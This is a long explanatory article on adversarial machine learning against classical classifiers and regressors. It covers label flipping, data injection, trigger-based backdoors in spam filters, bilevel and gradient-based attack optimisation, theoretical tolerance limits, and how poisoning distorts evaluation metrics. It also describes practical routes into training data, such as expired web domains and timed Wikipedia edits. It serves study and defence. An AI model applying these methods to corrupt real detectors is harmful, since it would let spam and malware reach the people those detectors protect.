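# Adversarial attacks on supervised learning: false labels, injected data and altered inputs in regression, logistic models, trees and forests

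## What can an attacker change in a supervised model's data?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm builds a predictive model from examples labeled with the right answer. A spam filter, for example, is trained on past emails labeled "spam" or "legitimate" and then assigns one of those labels to each new email. An attacker can alter the training data so that the resulting model is wrong, which is called poisoning, or alter an input without changing the model, which is called evasion. A spammer who rewords an email until the filter lets it through is using evasion.

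Both attacks exploit the way a model gets its parameters. A training example consists of a label and some features, which are numbers that describe the input (how often the word "prize" occurs in an email, say). A loss function measures how far the model's output for an example lies from the label. Training then looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss. For m examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a model f with parameters θ, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write this as

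θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/m) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

Poisoning can work because nothing in the formula distinguishes a true label from a false one. The task is regression if the labels are numbers, such as prices, and classification if they are categories.

### Four models

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant called the bias: ŷ = w·x + b. The usual loss is the squared error, (y − ŷ)², and its average over a set of examples is the mean squared error. An error of 10 therefore adds a hundred times as much to the loss as an error of 1.

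Logistic regression is a classifier, despite its name. It computes the same weighted sum, z = w·x + b, and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The model classifies an email as "spam" if p is above 0.5 and as "legitimate" otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classification changes (Jurafsky and Martin use that name for the 0.5 threshold itself). The model's loss, called log loss or cross-entropy, is −ln p for an example labelled "spam" and −ln(1 − p) for one labelled "legitimate". Suppose a small filter has a weight of 1.5 for each "prize", a weight of −1 for each "meeting" and a bias of −0.5. An email that contains "prize" twice and no "meeting" gets z = 2.5 and p = 0.92. Its loss is 0.08 if the label is "spam" and 2.58 if the label is "legitimate". For more than two classes, the model has a separate set of weights for each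 class, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one.

A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no splits, such as "does 'prize' occur more than once?". Each answer leads to another split or to a leaf, which holds a prediction. The training algorithm picks splits one at a time, commonly by information gain, which is how much a split reduces label entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. Each leaf then predicts the majority label among the training examples that reach it. This procedure only approximates the minimisation in the formula above, because the algorithm fixes each split without checking whether a different one would allow better splits later.

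A random forest trains many such trees and outputs the class that gets the most votes from them. For each tree, the algorithm draws a training set of the original size from the original examples, at random and with replacement, so some examples appear several times and roughly 37% do not appear at all. It usually also restricts each split to a random selection of the features. This randomness makes the trees differ from one another.

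### When the attacker acts and what they may change

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The current edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning attacks occur during training and evasion attacks during deployment.

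Suppose a mail provider trains its filter on emails that users have marked with a "spam" or "not spam" button. A spammer who controls some of the accounts can mark the two-"prize" email as legitimate. This is called label flipping, because it changes the email's label but not its text. The example's loss under the small filter rises from 0.08 to 2.58, and retraining will tend to move the weights to reduce it. Vassilev and colleagues describe label flipping as a simple strategy that an attacker can use while knowing little about the system, but that may need a large percentage of bad examples to degrade a model overall.

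The spammer might instead have no influence over labels. In data injection, the attacker adds new examples and chooses their features, and sometimes their labels too. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attack that Nelson and colleagues devised in 2008 against the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends emails full of words from ordinary correspondence. These emails enter the training set correctly labeled as spam, but the filter then gives a higher spam score to real correspondence that contains the same words, and legitimate mail ends up in the spam folder. The attacker can take the words from the victim's mail if they have seen some of it, or from a dictionary if they haven't.

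NIST calls this kind of restriction a label limit, and poisoning under it clean-label poisoning. The restriction is realistic. For example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform that collects data for malware detectors, but the label comes from antivirus signatures or other outside methods.

Sources differ on how to separate label flipping from data injection. NIST's glossary limits label flipping to changes in the training labels, but the main text of the same document also applies the term to attackers who generate new examples with wrong labels. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, even classifies an attack on SpamBayes as label flipping, although the attacker alters the text of the emails and not their labels. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing attacks, because an attacker who adds examples also controls their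 features, which is a considerable extra power.

Evasion requires no access to the training data. The spammer takes the email that contains "prize" twice and appends the word "meeting". Adding it twice lowers the probability of spam to 0.62, which is still too high, and adding it a third time lowers it to 0.38, so the email reaches the inbox. Researchers demonstrated attacks of this type on linear spam filters as early as 2004. The attack needs a limit, because a spammer who can rewrite the whole email can always send a harmless one. This limit, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attack may make under a stated distance. If distance is the number of added words, an attack that only adds "meeting" needs a budget of at least three to succeed on this email.

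### How much of the training set

The corresponding quantity for poisoning is the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker alters or adds. The reported rate depends on the denominator. In a training set of 1,000 emails, 300 of them spam, an attacker who flips the labels of 60 spam emails alters 6% of the whole set and 20% of the spam class. An attacker who instead injects 60 emails has a poisoning rate of 6% relative to the original set, or 5.7% relative to the enlarged set of 1,060. The gap grows as the attacker injects more emails. With 1,000 injected emails, the rate is 100% relative to the original set and 50% relative to the enlarged set that the algorithm trains on.

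*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey whose framework inspired NIST's classification of poisoning, defines the poisoned training set as the clean samples plus the poisoning samples. It classes an attack as small if it poisons up to 10% of the training set and medium if it poisons up to 30%. Those limits are high for an attacker who has to create or take over accounts one by one.

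Random relabelling falsifies fewer labels than the attacker selects, because some of the new labels match the old ones. If an attacker picks 10% of the examples in a two-class problem and draws a new label for each at random, about half of the redrawn labels stay the same, so only about 5% of all labels are false. With ten classes, the same procedure falsifies about 9%. A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator and the method used to choose the new labels.

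### What the attacker wants

NIST separates attacks that make a system unusable (availability breakdown) from attacks that make it produce the attacker's preferred answers (integrity violation). A third category, privacy compromise, covers the theft of information. Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning attacks into three types by aim, including indiscriminate and targeted attacks. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to maximise the model's error on clean test data, for example to make a filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the predictions only for chosen inputs, such as every invoice from one company.

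A backdoor is a targeted attack that works through a trigger. For example, a spammer might add emails to a spam filter's training set that contain an odd string of characters and are labeled "legitimate". The filter learns to associate the string with legitimate mail, and the spammer can later put it into any email they want delivered. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

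An attacker's aim is separate from the method used, although experiments often match each aim with one method. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) treats label flipping as the indiscriminate attack and backdoors as the targeted one. It compares logistic regression, a random forest and a linear support vector machine (another classifier with a straight decision boundary) on images of digits and clothing. But label flipping also works well for targeted attacks, because someone who controls the labels can attach the wrong one to several examples that resemble the target.

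The term "targeted" also causes confusion. Qiu uses it for attacks that push inputs into one chosen wrong class, which Cinà and colleagues call error-specific. In a two-class problem, choosing the wrong class makes no difference because there is only one. With ten classes, making a model classify a 7 as a 1 is a narrower task than making it classify the 7 as any other digit.

The attacker's goal also limits where the attack can happen. Some organisations outsource the whole training process, which gives a dishonest contractor complete control. Cinà and colleagues observe that an indiscriminate attack would make little sense there, since the client would check the delivered model's accuracy and reject it. A backdoor, however, could pass that check.

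### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings. Few real attackers know that much, but assuming they do lets researchers measure the worst case. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker should also hold against weaker ones. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs.

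Such an attacker can still plan ahead with a surrogate model. The spammer collects emails, trains a filter on them, uses full knowledge of that filter to design an attack, and then tries the attack on the real filter. It often works there too, though this isn't guaranteed. As of 2022, most black-box poisoning attacks relied on surrogates, according to Cinà and colleagues. NIST instead classifies surrogate-based poisoning as gray-box, because the attacker usually has partial knowledge, such as the type of model or access to similar data. Cinà and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows the test inputs, since an attack designed around one email may have no effect on another of the same class.

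Real attackers can use much less sophisticated methods than these. In a study cited by Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

### Counting the errors

To measure the damage, an evaluator runs the model on test examples with trustworthy labels and counts the outcomes in a confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted ones. The invented counts below show how two versions of a filter, one trained on clean data and one on poisoned data, classify 1,000 test emails.

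| True label | Clean filter: "spam" | Clean filter: "legitimate" | Poisoned filter: "spam" | Poisoned filter: "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (200) | 180 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| Legitimate (800) | 40 | 760 | 5 | 795 |

With spam as the positive class, the clean filter has 180 true positives (TP), 20 false negatives (FN), 40 false positives (FP) and 760 true negatives. Its accuracy, the share of correct predictions, falls from 94% to 85.5% under the attack. The drop looks moderate only because most mail is legitimate, so even a filter that let everything through would score 80%. Lecture slides from Wellesley College give a more extreme example, in which a detector searching for 100 relevant paragraphs among a million would be 99.99% accurate if it never found any.

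Hockenmaier, in *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, gives the standard formulas for two more informative measures, recall and precision. Recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of spam that the filter catches, and it falls from 0.90 to 0.30. Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of emails marked as spam that are spam. It rises from 0.82 to 0.92 because the poisoned filter marks so few emails that it seldom marks a legitimate one. An evaluator who looked only at precision would conclude that the attack had improved the filter.

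The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). It drops from 0.86 to 0.45 for spam and from 0.96 to 0.92 for legitimate mail. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class scores, as in *Learning to Weight for Text Classification* (2019), so a small class counts as much as a large one. Here it drops from 0.91 to 0.68. Micro-F1 pools the counts of all classes before applying the formula, and it equals accuracy when every example has exactly one true and one predicted label.

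Some papers use the same name for a different quantity, which they get by averaging precision and recall over the classes and then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. This gives 0.75 instead of 0.68 for the poisoned filter, but both versions give 0.91 for the clean filter. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the two can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. An evaluator can trace a fall in the average of class F1 scores to particular classes, but the other version does not break down by class, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out.

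All of these measures suit indiscriminate attacks, which usually show up in routine monitoring, but they barely change under targeted ones. If a spammer needs only one email to get through, one count in the table changes by one and accuracy changes by a tenth of a percentage point. For targeted attacks and backdoors, evaluators therefore also report an attack success rate, the share of the chosen or trigger-bearing inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wants.

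## Why can false training data mislead a model?

To poison a model, an attacker must be able to influence its training data, and many organisations deliberately use data from outsiders. Mail providers learn from their users' spam reports, labelling projects pay strangers to sort pictures, and developers download whole datasets from the web. An attacker can submit false examples through the same channels, and no training algorithm can fully correct for them.

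### Routes into the training data

User reports are the route with the clearest evidence of real attacks. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Gmail faced at least four large attempts at this kind of label flipping between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team, so his account is first-hand, but he gives no figure for the damage, and the attempts may have achieved little.

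Attackers also use reports against legitimate content. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to lower its ranking. Bursztein counts this as poisoning, though a ranking can fall without any model learning from the ratings.

An attacker can get emails into a spam filter's training set without falsely reporting any mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno et al., 2008), which studies SpamBayes, describes three ways. If the filter retrains on all incoming mail, anything the attacker sends becomes training data. If users label their mail by hand, they will correctly label the attacker's emails as spam, and the attack works with that label. If the filter retrains only on its mistakes, the attacker may be able to design emails that it misclassifies.

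Researchers demonstrated the attack in a laboratory on a public collection of emails. With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 attack emails made the filter useless to most users. They were about 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the text, because each contained tens of thousands of words. At 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, the attacker's words outnumbered the original words by more than six to one. A second version of the attack blocks one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam full of words the bid is likely to contain. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the target emails.

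Some early tests of "Bayesian poisoning" were evasion attacks, which left the training data unchanged. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two such attacks on the spam filter POPFile, which Graham-Cumming had presented in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a spam email, and only 0.04% of the altered emails got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 such emails to a single user, each with a web bug, a remote image that shows the sender whether an email has reached its recipient. He then trained a second filter on the results and found a small set of words that could get spam delivered.

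Graham-Cumming poisoned a spam filter in a 2006 experiment. Such filters typically use the share of spam emails that contain a word to estimate how strongly that word indicates spam. An attacker can lower this share for every word in the existing spam by sending spam that contains none of them. If "prize" occurs in 500 of 1,000 spam emails, its share is 0.5. Adding 9,000 spam emails that each consist of one made-up word lowers the share to 0.05. The filter in the experiment labelled each message and then added it to its own training data with that label. It caught 99.80% of the real spam before the attack, and slightly under 97% after Graham-Cumming had inserted 341,700 one-word emails, a hundred for each real spam email. He concluded that the attack worked but was impractical. By his account, Stern, Mason and Shepherd had a larger effect in 2004, when they added common English words to the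 spam used to train and test a filter. Its precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Crowd labelling gives outsiders direct control of the labels. *AI Product Security* (2023), a primer for developers, rates the risk of poisoning as higher for products whose makers have little control over data collection, as in crowd-sourcing. Retraining adds to the risk. *Man vs. Machine* (2014), a study of detecting malicious crowd workers, notes that attackers can pollute the new training data these detectors periodically need. Neither work describes an actual incident. Threat-intelligence platforms that accept files from anyone are similarly exposed.

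Many datasets scraped from the web are only lists of web addresses with captions, so everyone who uses one has to download the pictures again. If the owner of a web domain lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. The captions stay fixed in the list, so this attacker alters the features and not the labels.

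The same researchers found a way to poison copies of Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia copies articles into its official snapshots in a predictable order, so an attacker can time a false edit to land just before an article is copied. Carlini and colleagues showed that both attacks were feasible, but in 2023 they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. After a warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they examined added checks for altered files. Developers mostly use these collections for large neural networks, but a small dataset scraped in the same way has the same weakness.

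Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They concluded that poisoning is possible in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker can alter an unrealistically large fraction of the training data. For example, if outsiders can alter only 1% of a company's training data, most published attacks would fail because they need to alter more than that.

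### A lie looks like a rare truth

Training minimises the average loss on the training set, but the owner of a model cares about its loss on future inputs. Training loss is a good guide to future loss only if both sets of examples come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of example is as common in training as in use. *Learning from Untrusted Data* observes that the vast majority of theoretical results in machine learning assume that the training data reliably reflect what the model should learn.

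Poisoning breaks this assumption. Suppose that true examples follow a distribution D, and that the attacker supplies a share η of the whole training set from a distribution Q of their own choice. With plenty of data, training then comes down to minimising

(1 − η) · E_D[L(f(x; θ), y)] + η · E_Q[L(f(x; θ), y)],

where E_D and E_Q are averages over the two distributions. The owner wants only the first term to be small. The algorithm minimises the sum, however, and the parameters with the smallest sum may fit the true examples badly.

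False training data can mislead a model because nothing in an example shows the learning algorithm whether it came from an attacker. Suppose an email contains "prize" twice and is labelled "legitimate". A spammer may have attached that label, or the label may be correct because the email is a school's invitation to its prize-giving. The features and the label are the same in both cases, so a spam filter will let the spammer's mail through if it fits such examples and block the school's if it ignores them.

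### How much false data any algorithm can tolerate

Kearns and Li proved a theorem about this ambiguity in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, each training example is true with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an adversary chooses the example's features and label instead. The adversary knows the true answers, the distribution of the examples and the learning algorithm's internal state. The algorithm should, with high probability, produce a classifier whose error is below e on each of the two classes.

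Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most e if the fraction of false examples, η, is e/(1 + e) or more. For an error of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1% of all examples, which is one false example for every ten true ones.

Their proof constructs two worlds that produce the same training data. Suppose that lottery emails are always spam and work emails are always legitimate. In world 1, newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate, and in world 2 it is the other way round. In both worlds, lottery emails make up 90% of the spam and work emails make up 90% of the legitimate mail, while newsletters and invoices supply the remaining 10% of their respective classes. The adversary in world 1 inserts invoices labelled "spam" and newsletters labelled "legitimate". The adversary in world 2 inserts newsletters labelled "spam" and invoices labelled "legitimate".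 If η is 1/11, every 11 emails with a given label consist on average of the following:

| Label | Emails | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 9 lottery emails | True | True |
| Spam | 1 newsletter | True | False |
| Spam | 1 invoice | False | True |
| Legitimate | 9 work emails | True | True |
| Legitimate | 1 newsletter | False | True |
| Legitimate | 1 invoice | True | False |

The algorithm receives only the first two columns, which are the same in both worlds. If its classifier marks newsletters as spam and invoices as legitimate, it makes no errors in world 1 but misclassifies 10% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate mail in world 2. Marking both kinds as spam loses 10% of the legitimate mail in either world, and marking both as legitimate lets through 10% of the spam. Every option therefore has an error of 10% on some class in at least one world. More data cannot help,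 because it arrives in the same proportions. An adversary who controls a larger share of the data can supply true examples some of the time, so higher rates of adversarial data are no easier to tolerate.

The argument applies only to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. A classifier that labelled each newsletter and invoice by coin toss would get only half of them wrong, an error of 5% on each class in both worlds. The theorem's only other requirement is that the type of model is flexible enough to represent both worlds, as logistic regression and decision trees are with suitable features.

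Kearns and Li also showed that learning can succeed if the malicious share is below e/4, which is 2.5% for an error of 10%. A classifier that disagrees with at most 5% of a large sample from each class then very probably has an error below 10%. A classifier with an error of 10% or more would disagree with at least a tenth of the true examples. These make up at least 97.5% of the sample, so it would disagree with about 9.75% of the sample or more, even if it agreed with every false example. A perfect classifier would disagree only with the false examples, about 2.5% of the sample at most, so a large enough sample separates the two cases.

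Finding a classifier that fits so well can take too much computation, and minimising disagreements is NP-complete for linear classifiers. Close to the limit, the amount of data needed also becomes an obstacle. Let Δ be the gap between the limit and the malicious share. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that any algorithm needs on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the type of model can label in every possible way. Choosing the classifier with the fewest disagreements needs at least on the order of d·e/Δ² examples. If e is 0.1, Δ is 0.01 and d is 50, these come to 6,000 and 50,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. Fitting the training set as closely as possible is therefore not always the best response to heavy poisoning.

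The limit is far lower for an algorithm that learns from only one class. For rules of the form "spam if all of these words occur", Kearns and Li proved that such an algorithm can tolerate a share of malicious examples of less than e/(n − 1), where e is the desired error and n is the number of words to choose from. With 100 words and a desired error of 10%, that is about 0.1% of the examples.

The adversary in this model replaces a random selection of examples, roughly like a spammer who controls some of a provider's accounts. An intruder in the provider's database could instead read the whole training set and choose which examples to corrupt. Theorists call the first case malicious noise and the second nasty noise. In both cases, a learner essentially cannot get its error below the share of corrupted examples, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues,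 2025) restates. A brute-force search for the best-fitting classifier comes within a constant factor of that limit.

Blanc and colleagues also showed that the intruder's extra choice makes almost no difference to what an efficient algorithm can do if it has to work for every distribution of inputs. But if the algorithm has to work for only one fixed distribution, then under a standard cryptographic assumption there are learning problems in which the tolerable malicious rate exceeds the tolerable nasty rate by an arbitrarily large factor.

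None of these results predicts the damage to a particular dataset. Kearns and Li's theorem concerns the worst distribution, which they built so that the ambiguous emails make up exactly a share e of each class. Such emails may be much rarer in a real mailbox, and a filter with a poisoning rate of 9.1% may then lose far less than 10% of its accuracy. It may also lose far more, because the theorem describes the best possible algorithm, and the filter may use a worse one. SpamBayes, for example, became useless at a poisoning rate of 1%. In the theorem, the adversary can replace features as well as labels, so the result does not apply directly to label flipping. If label errors are random, many learning algorithms can be adapted to cope with any error rate below one half.

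### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible has to work out what the victim's algorithm will learn from each possible set of false examples. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise over P in C: (1/n) Σ L(f(xⱼ′; θ̂(P)), yⱼ′)

where θ̂(P) = argmin over θ of Σ L(f(x; θ), y), summed over all (x, y) in T ∪ P.

The second line describes the victim's training, where T is the set of clean training examples, P is the set of false ones, and θ̂(P) is the parameters the victim gets by training on both. The first line describes the attacker's problem. C contains every set of false examples that the attacker could produce, such as all sets of up to 60 emails that users would label as spam. The attacker measures the damage on the n correctly labelled examples (xⱼ′, yⱼ′), which are usually the attacker's own because the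 attacker can't access the victim's test data. L is the loss, as before. In label flipping, the attacker changes labels within T, and the victim trains on the altered T.

This version describes an indiscriminate attack. For a targeted attack, Goldblum and colleagues replace the first line with a minimisation. The attacker looks for the P that gives the smallest loss when the target input is paired with the label the attacker wants.

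Solving the problem exactly is hard because false examples do their damage only through training, so the attacker has to train a model to test each candidate P. Trying every candidate is impossible, since there are about 2 × 10⁹⁷ ways to choose 60 labels out of 1,000 to flip. Ranking the examples one by one doesn't work either, because their effects interact. Two false examples may move the decision boundary together even if neither does so alone, and adding one harmful example to another may do little extra damage. If the attacker can also choose features from a continuous range, the damage may have many local maxima, and a step-by-step search can get stuck at a poor one.

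The task is much easier if a formula gives the victim's parameters. The simplest such model predicts the same number for every input, and the number that minimizes squared error is the mean of the labels. Suppose nine houses sold for an average of $200,000, and the attacker can add one false sale at any price from zero to $1 million. A false price of zero lowers the prediction by $20,000, and a price of $1 million raises it by $80,000. The mean squared error on the true sales grows by the square of the shift, so the higher price increases the error sixteen times as much. The attacker has solved both levels of the problem without training a model. In linear regression, the formula also involves the features, which give some examples more leverage than others.

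Nelson and colleagues found the best attack on SpamBayes by similar reasoning. Before a smoothing step, the filter gives each word w the score

N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w)),

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain the word. Suppose there are 5,000 of each, and a word occurs in 2 spam emails and 20 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. If the attacker sends 101 spam emails that contain the word, its score rises to 0.83. The score of one word doesn't affect the score of another, and raising a word's score never makes an email look less like spam. The best attack email therefore contains every possible word, and an email with a whole dictionary in it is the practical approximation.

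Logistic regression has no such formula, but its parameters usually change smoothly when a false example changes slightly, so the attacker can follow a gradient. Let A be the damage, p one feature of a false example and F the victim's total training loss. By the chain rule, dA/dp is the gradient of A with respect to θ̂ multiplied by dθ̂/dp. The attacker can compute the first factor directly. For the second, the attacker uses the fact that the gradient of F is zero at the fitted parameters. Differentiating that condition gives

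dθ̂/dp = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇F)/∂p,

where ∇F is the gradient of F with respect to the parameters and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which must be invertible. The attacker moves p a small step in the direction that increases A, fits the model again and repeats the calculation.

According to Goldblum and colleagues, early attacks of this type, such as the one Biggio and colleagues devised in 2012 against support vector machines, required solving the victim's training problem exactly. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the exact solution with several steps of gradient descent and differentiated through those steps. This extended the method to neural networks, but it used so much memory that they had to craft the false examples one at a time.

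Gradients are little direct help in attacking a decision tree. A small change to one example usually leaves every split and every leaf's majority label unchanged, and a slightly larger one may replace a split, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker has to rely on rules of thumb or a surrogate model. Even where gradients work, they may lead only to a local maximum of the damage, in which case the damage measured in an experiment is a lower bound on what the best attack could do.

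## How do false labels become wrong predictions with two classes and with many?

Flipped labels cause wrong predictions by changing how often each label occurs among similar training examples. A classifier with plenty of data learns roughly these frequencies. If 60% of the training emails that resemble a message are labeled "spam", the model gives the message a spam probability of about 0.6. The predicted label changes when flips make a different label the most frequent. This applies to any algorithm flexible enough to learn the frequencies, so it provides a baseline for judging particular algorithms.

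### How flips move the threshold between two classes

Let p be the true probability that an input belongs to the positive class, such as spam or malware. Suppose the attacker flips a share r₁ of the positive examples and a share r₀ of the negative ones, choosing at random within each class. A positive label in the poisoned set then belongs either to a positive example that kept its label or to a negative example with a flipped one. The learned probability is therefore

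q = (1 − r₁)p + r₀(1 − p) = r₀ + (1 − r₀ − r₁)p.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give the same formula with flip rates that may vary from input to input. The model predicts "positive" if q is above 0.5, which happens if p is above

p* = (0.5 − r₀)/(1 − r₀ − r₁).

This assumes that r₀ and r₁ add up to less than 1. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) includes this condition in its definition of class-conditional noise, the usual name for flips whose rate depends only on the true class. If the rates add up to exactly 1, q is the same for every input and the labels carry no information.

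If both rates equal r, the formula gives p* = (0.5 − r)/(1 − 2r) = 0.5, so uniform flips don't move the threshold at any rate below one half. Flipping labels in one direction is more effective. With r₁ = 0.3 and r₀ = 0, the threshold rises to 0.5/0.7, or 0.714. The model now predicts "negative" for every input with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.714, and the positives among them become false negatives. The threshold rises faster as the attacker flips more labels. It is 0.556 when r₁ is 0.1, 0.833 when r₁ is 0.4, and 1 when r₁ is 0.5. At that point the model stops predicting "positive" even for unmistakable cases.

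Consider an invented test of a malware detector on 10,000 files, 200 of them malware. The files fall into three groups:

- 100 files with a malware probability of 0.9
- 100 files with a malware probability of 0.6
- 9,800 files with a malware probability of about 0.005, including 50 malware files

A detector trained on clean labels flags the first 200 files. If the attacker relabels 30% of the malware in the training set as benign, the probabilities the detector learns for the first two groups fall to 0.63 and 0.42, so it flags only the first group.

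| True label | Clean detector: "malware" | Clean detector: "benign" | Poisoned detector: "malware" | Poisoned detector: "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware (200) | 150 | 50 | 90 | 110 |
| Benign (9,800) | 50 | 9,750 | 10 | 9,790 |

Recall falls from 0.75 to 0.45, but accuracy only falls from 99.0% to 98.8%. As with the spam filter, accuracy barely reflects the damage because positives are rare. An attack that only turns "malware" predictions into "benign" ones can never lower accuracy by more than malware's share of the files, here two percentage points. The detector no longer flags 100 files, which adds 60 errors on malware but removes 40 false alarms on benign files. Changing the prediction from "positive" to "negative" for an input with probability p of being positive adds 2p − 1 errors on average, which is close to zero near the old threshold and at most 0.43 at the new one.

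The attack also requires few false labels. If malware is equally rare in the training set, 30% of the malware is only 0.6% of all training examples. Flipping the labels of half the malware, which is 1% of the training set, would stop the detector from flagging anything.

In *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration*, Ramirez, Yoon and colleagues (2021) tested a one-directional attack on detectors of Android apps that steal data, relabelling only the malware. A decision tree's false negatives rose far more than its false positives, as the formula predicts.

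### Moving the threshold back

The learned probability q increases linearly with p, so the attack doesn't change the order in which a model ranks inputs. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) describes it as well known that the best classifier for these flipped labels differs from the best one for clean labels only in its threshold. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the theory to gamma-ray astronomy, also identifies the threshold as the only difficulty. An owner who knew the flip rates could undo the damage by setting the threshold to the value of q at p = 0.5, which is 0.5(1 + r₀ − r₁). For the malware detector this is 0.35, so the files with a learned probability of 0.42 would be above the threshold again.

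Owners rarely know the flip rates and usually cannot infer them from the poisoned data. A learned probability of 0.42 may come from a true probability of 0.6 and an attacker who flipped 30% of the positives, or from a true probability of 0.42 and no attack. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, examine when recovery is possible. They cite a method by Liu and Guo that works without the flip rates if there are two equally common classes. This works because, when half of all examples are truly positive, the share of positive labels in the poisoned set is 0.5(1 − r₁) + 0.5r₀, which is the threshold the owner needs. An owner who has even a modest set of trustworthy labels can instead choose the threshold that works best on those.

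### Ten classes tolerate more random flips than two

Now suppose there are K classes, and p_k is the true probability of class k. The attacker falsifies a random share r of all labels and picks each false label evenly from the K − 1 wrong classes. The learned probability of class k is

q_k = (1 − r)p_k + (1 − p_k)·r/(K − 1) = r/(K − 1) + (1 − rK/(K − 1))·p_k.

The term r/(K − 1) is the same for every class, so the class with the highest true probability keeps the highest learned probability as long as the factor in front of p_k is positive. This requires r to be below (K − 1)/K, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. For example, if 80% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits are false, pictures of an unmistakable 7 are labeled "7" only 20% of the time, but they get each of the other nine labels just 8.9% of the time, so a model that has learned these frequencies still predicts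 "7".

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves more generally that the best classifier for the flipped labels is also the best for the clean ones if and only if every input's most probable class stays the same after the flips.

An attacker can break that condition with far fewer flips by giving all the flipped labels the same wrong class. If the attacker relabels a share r of the 7s as 1s, the model learns to give an unmistakable 7 a probability of 1 − r of being a 7 and r of being a 1, so its prediction changes once r exceeds 0.5. With ten equally common digits, this takes just over 5% of the training set. An otherwise perfect model then classifies every 7 as a 1, which reduces recall for 7s to zero and precision for 1s to 0.5. Accuracy is still 90% and macro-F1 is 0.87, so an evaluator has to check the scores for each class to see how complete the failure is. If the attacker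 instead relabels just over half of the examples of each digit as the next digit, the model gets every digit wrong.

Ambiguous inputs change sides earlier. For a picture that is a 7 with probability 0.7 and a 1 with probability 0.3, the attacker needs to relabel only 29% of the 7s. In general, the answer changes from class a to class b when the share of a's examples relabelled as b exceeds

½(1 − p_b/p_a).

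An attacker who can only add examples has to make more changes than one who can flip labels, because each flip removes a true label as well as adding a false one. To change the answer for unmistakable 7s, the attacker has to inject more than one copy labelled "1" for every true 7, which is just over 10% of the original training set.

### Choosing the false label

With many classes, the attacker has to decide which false label to use, and the published rules differ. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe a rule for margin-based models such as support vector machines, which compare the score of the labelled class with those of the other classes. The attacker uses the wrong class with the highest score. Lu and colleagues credit this rule to Koh and colleagues and base it on the multi-class hinge loss,

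L = max(0, 1 + max over j ≠ y of s_j − s_y),

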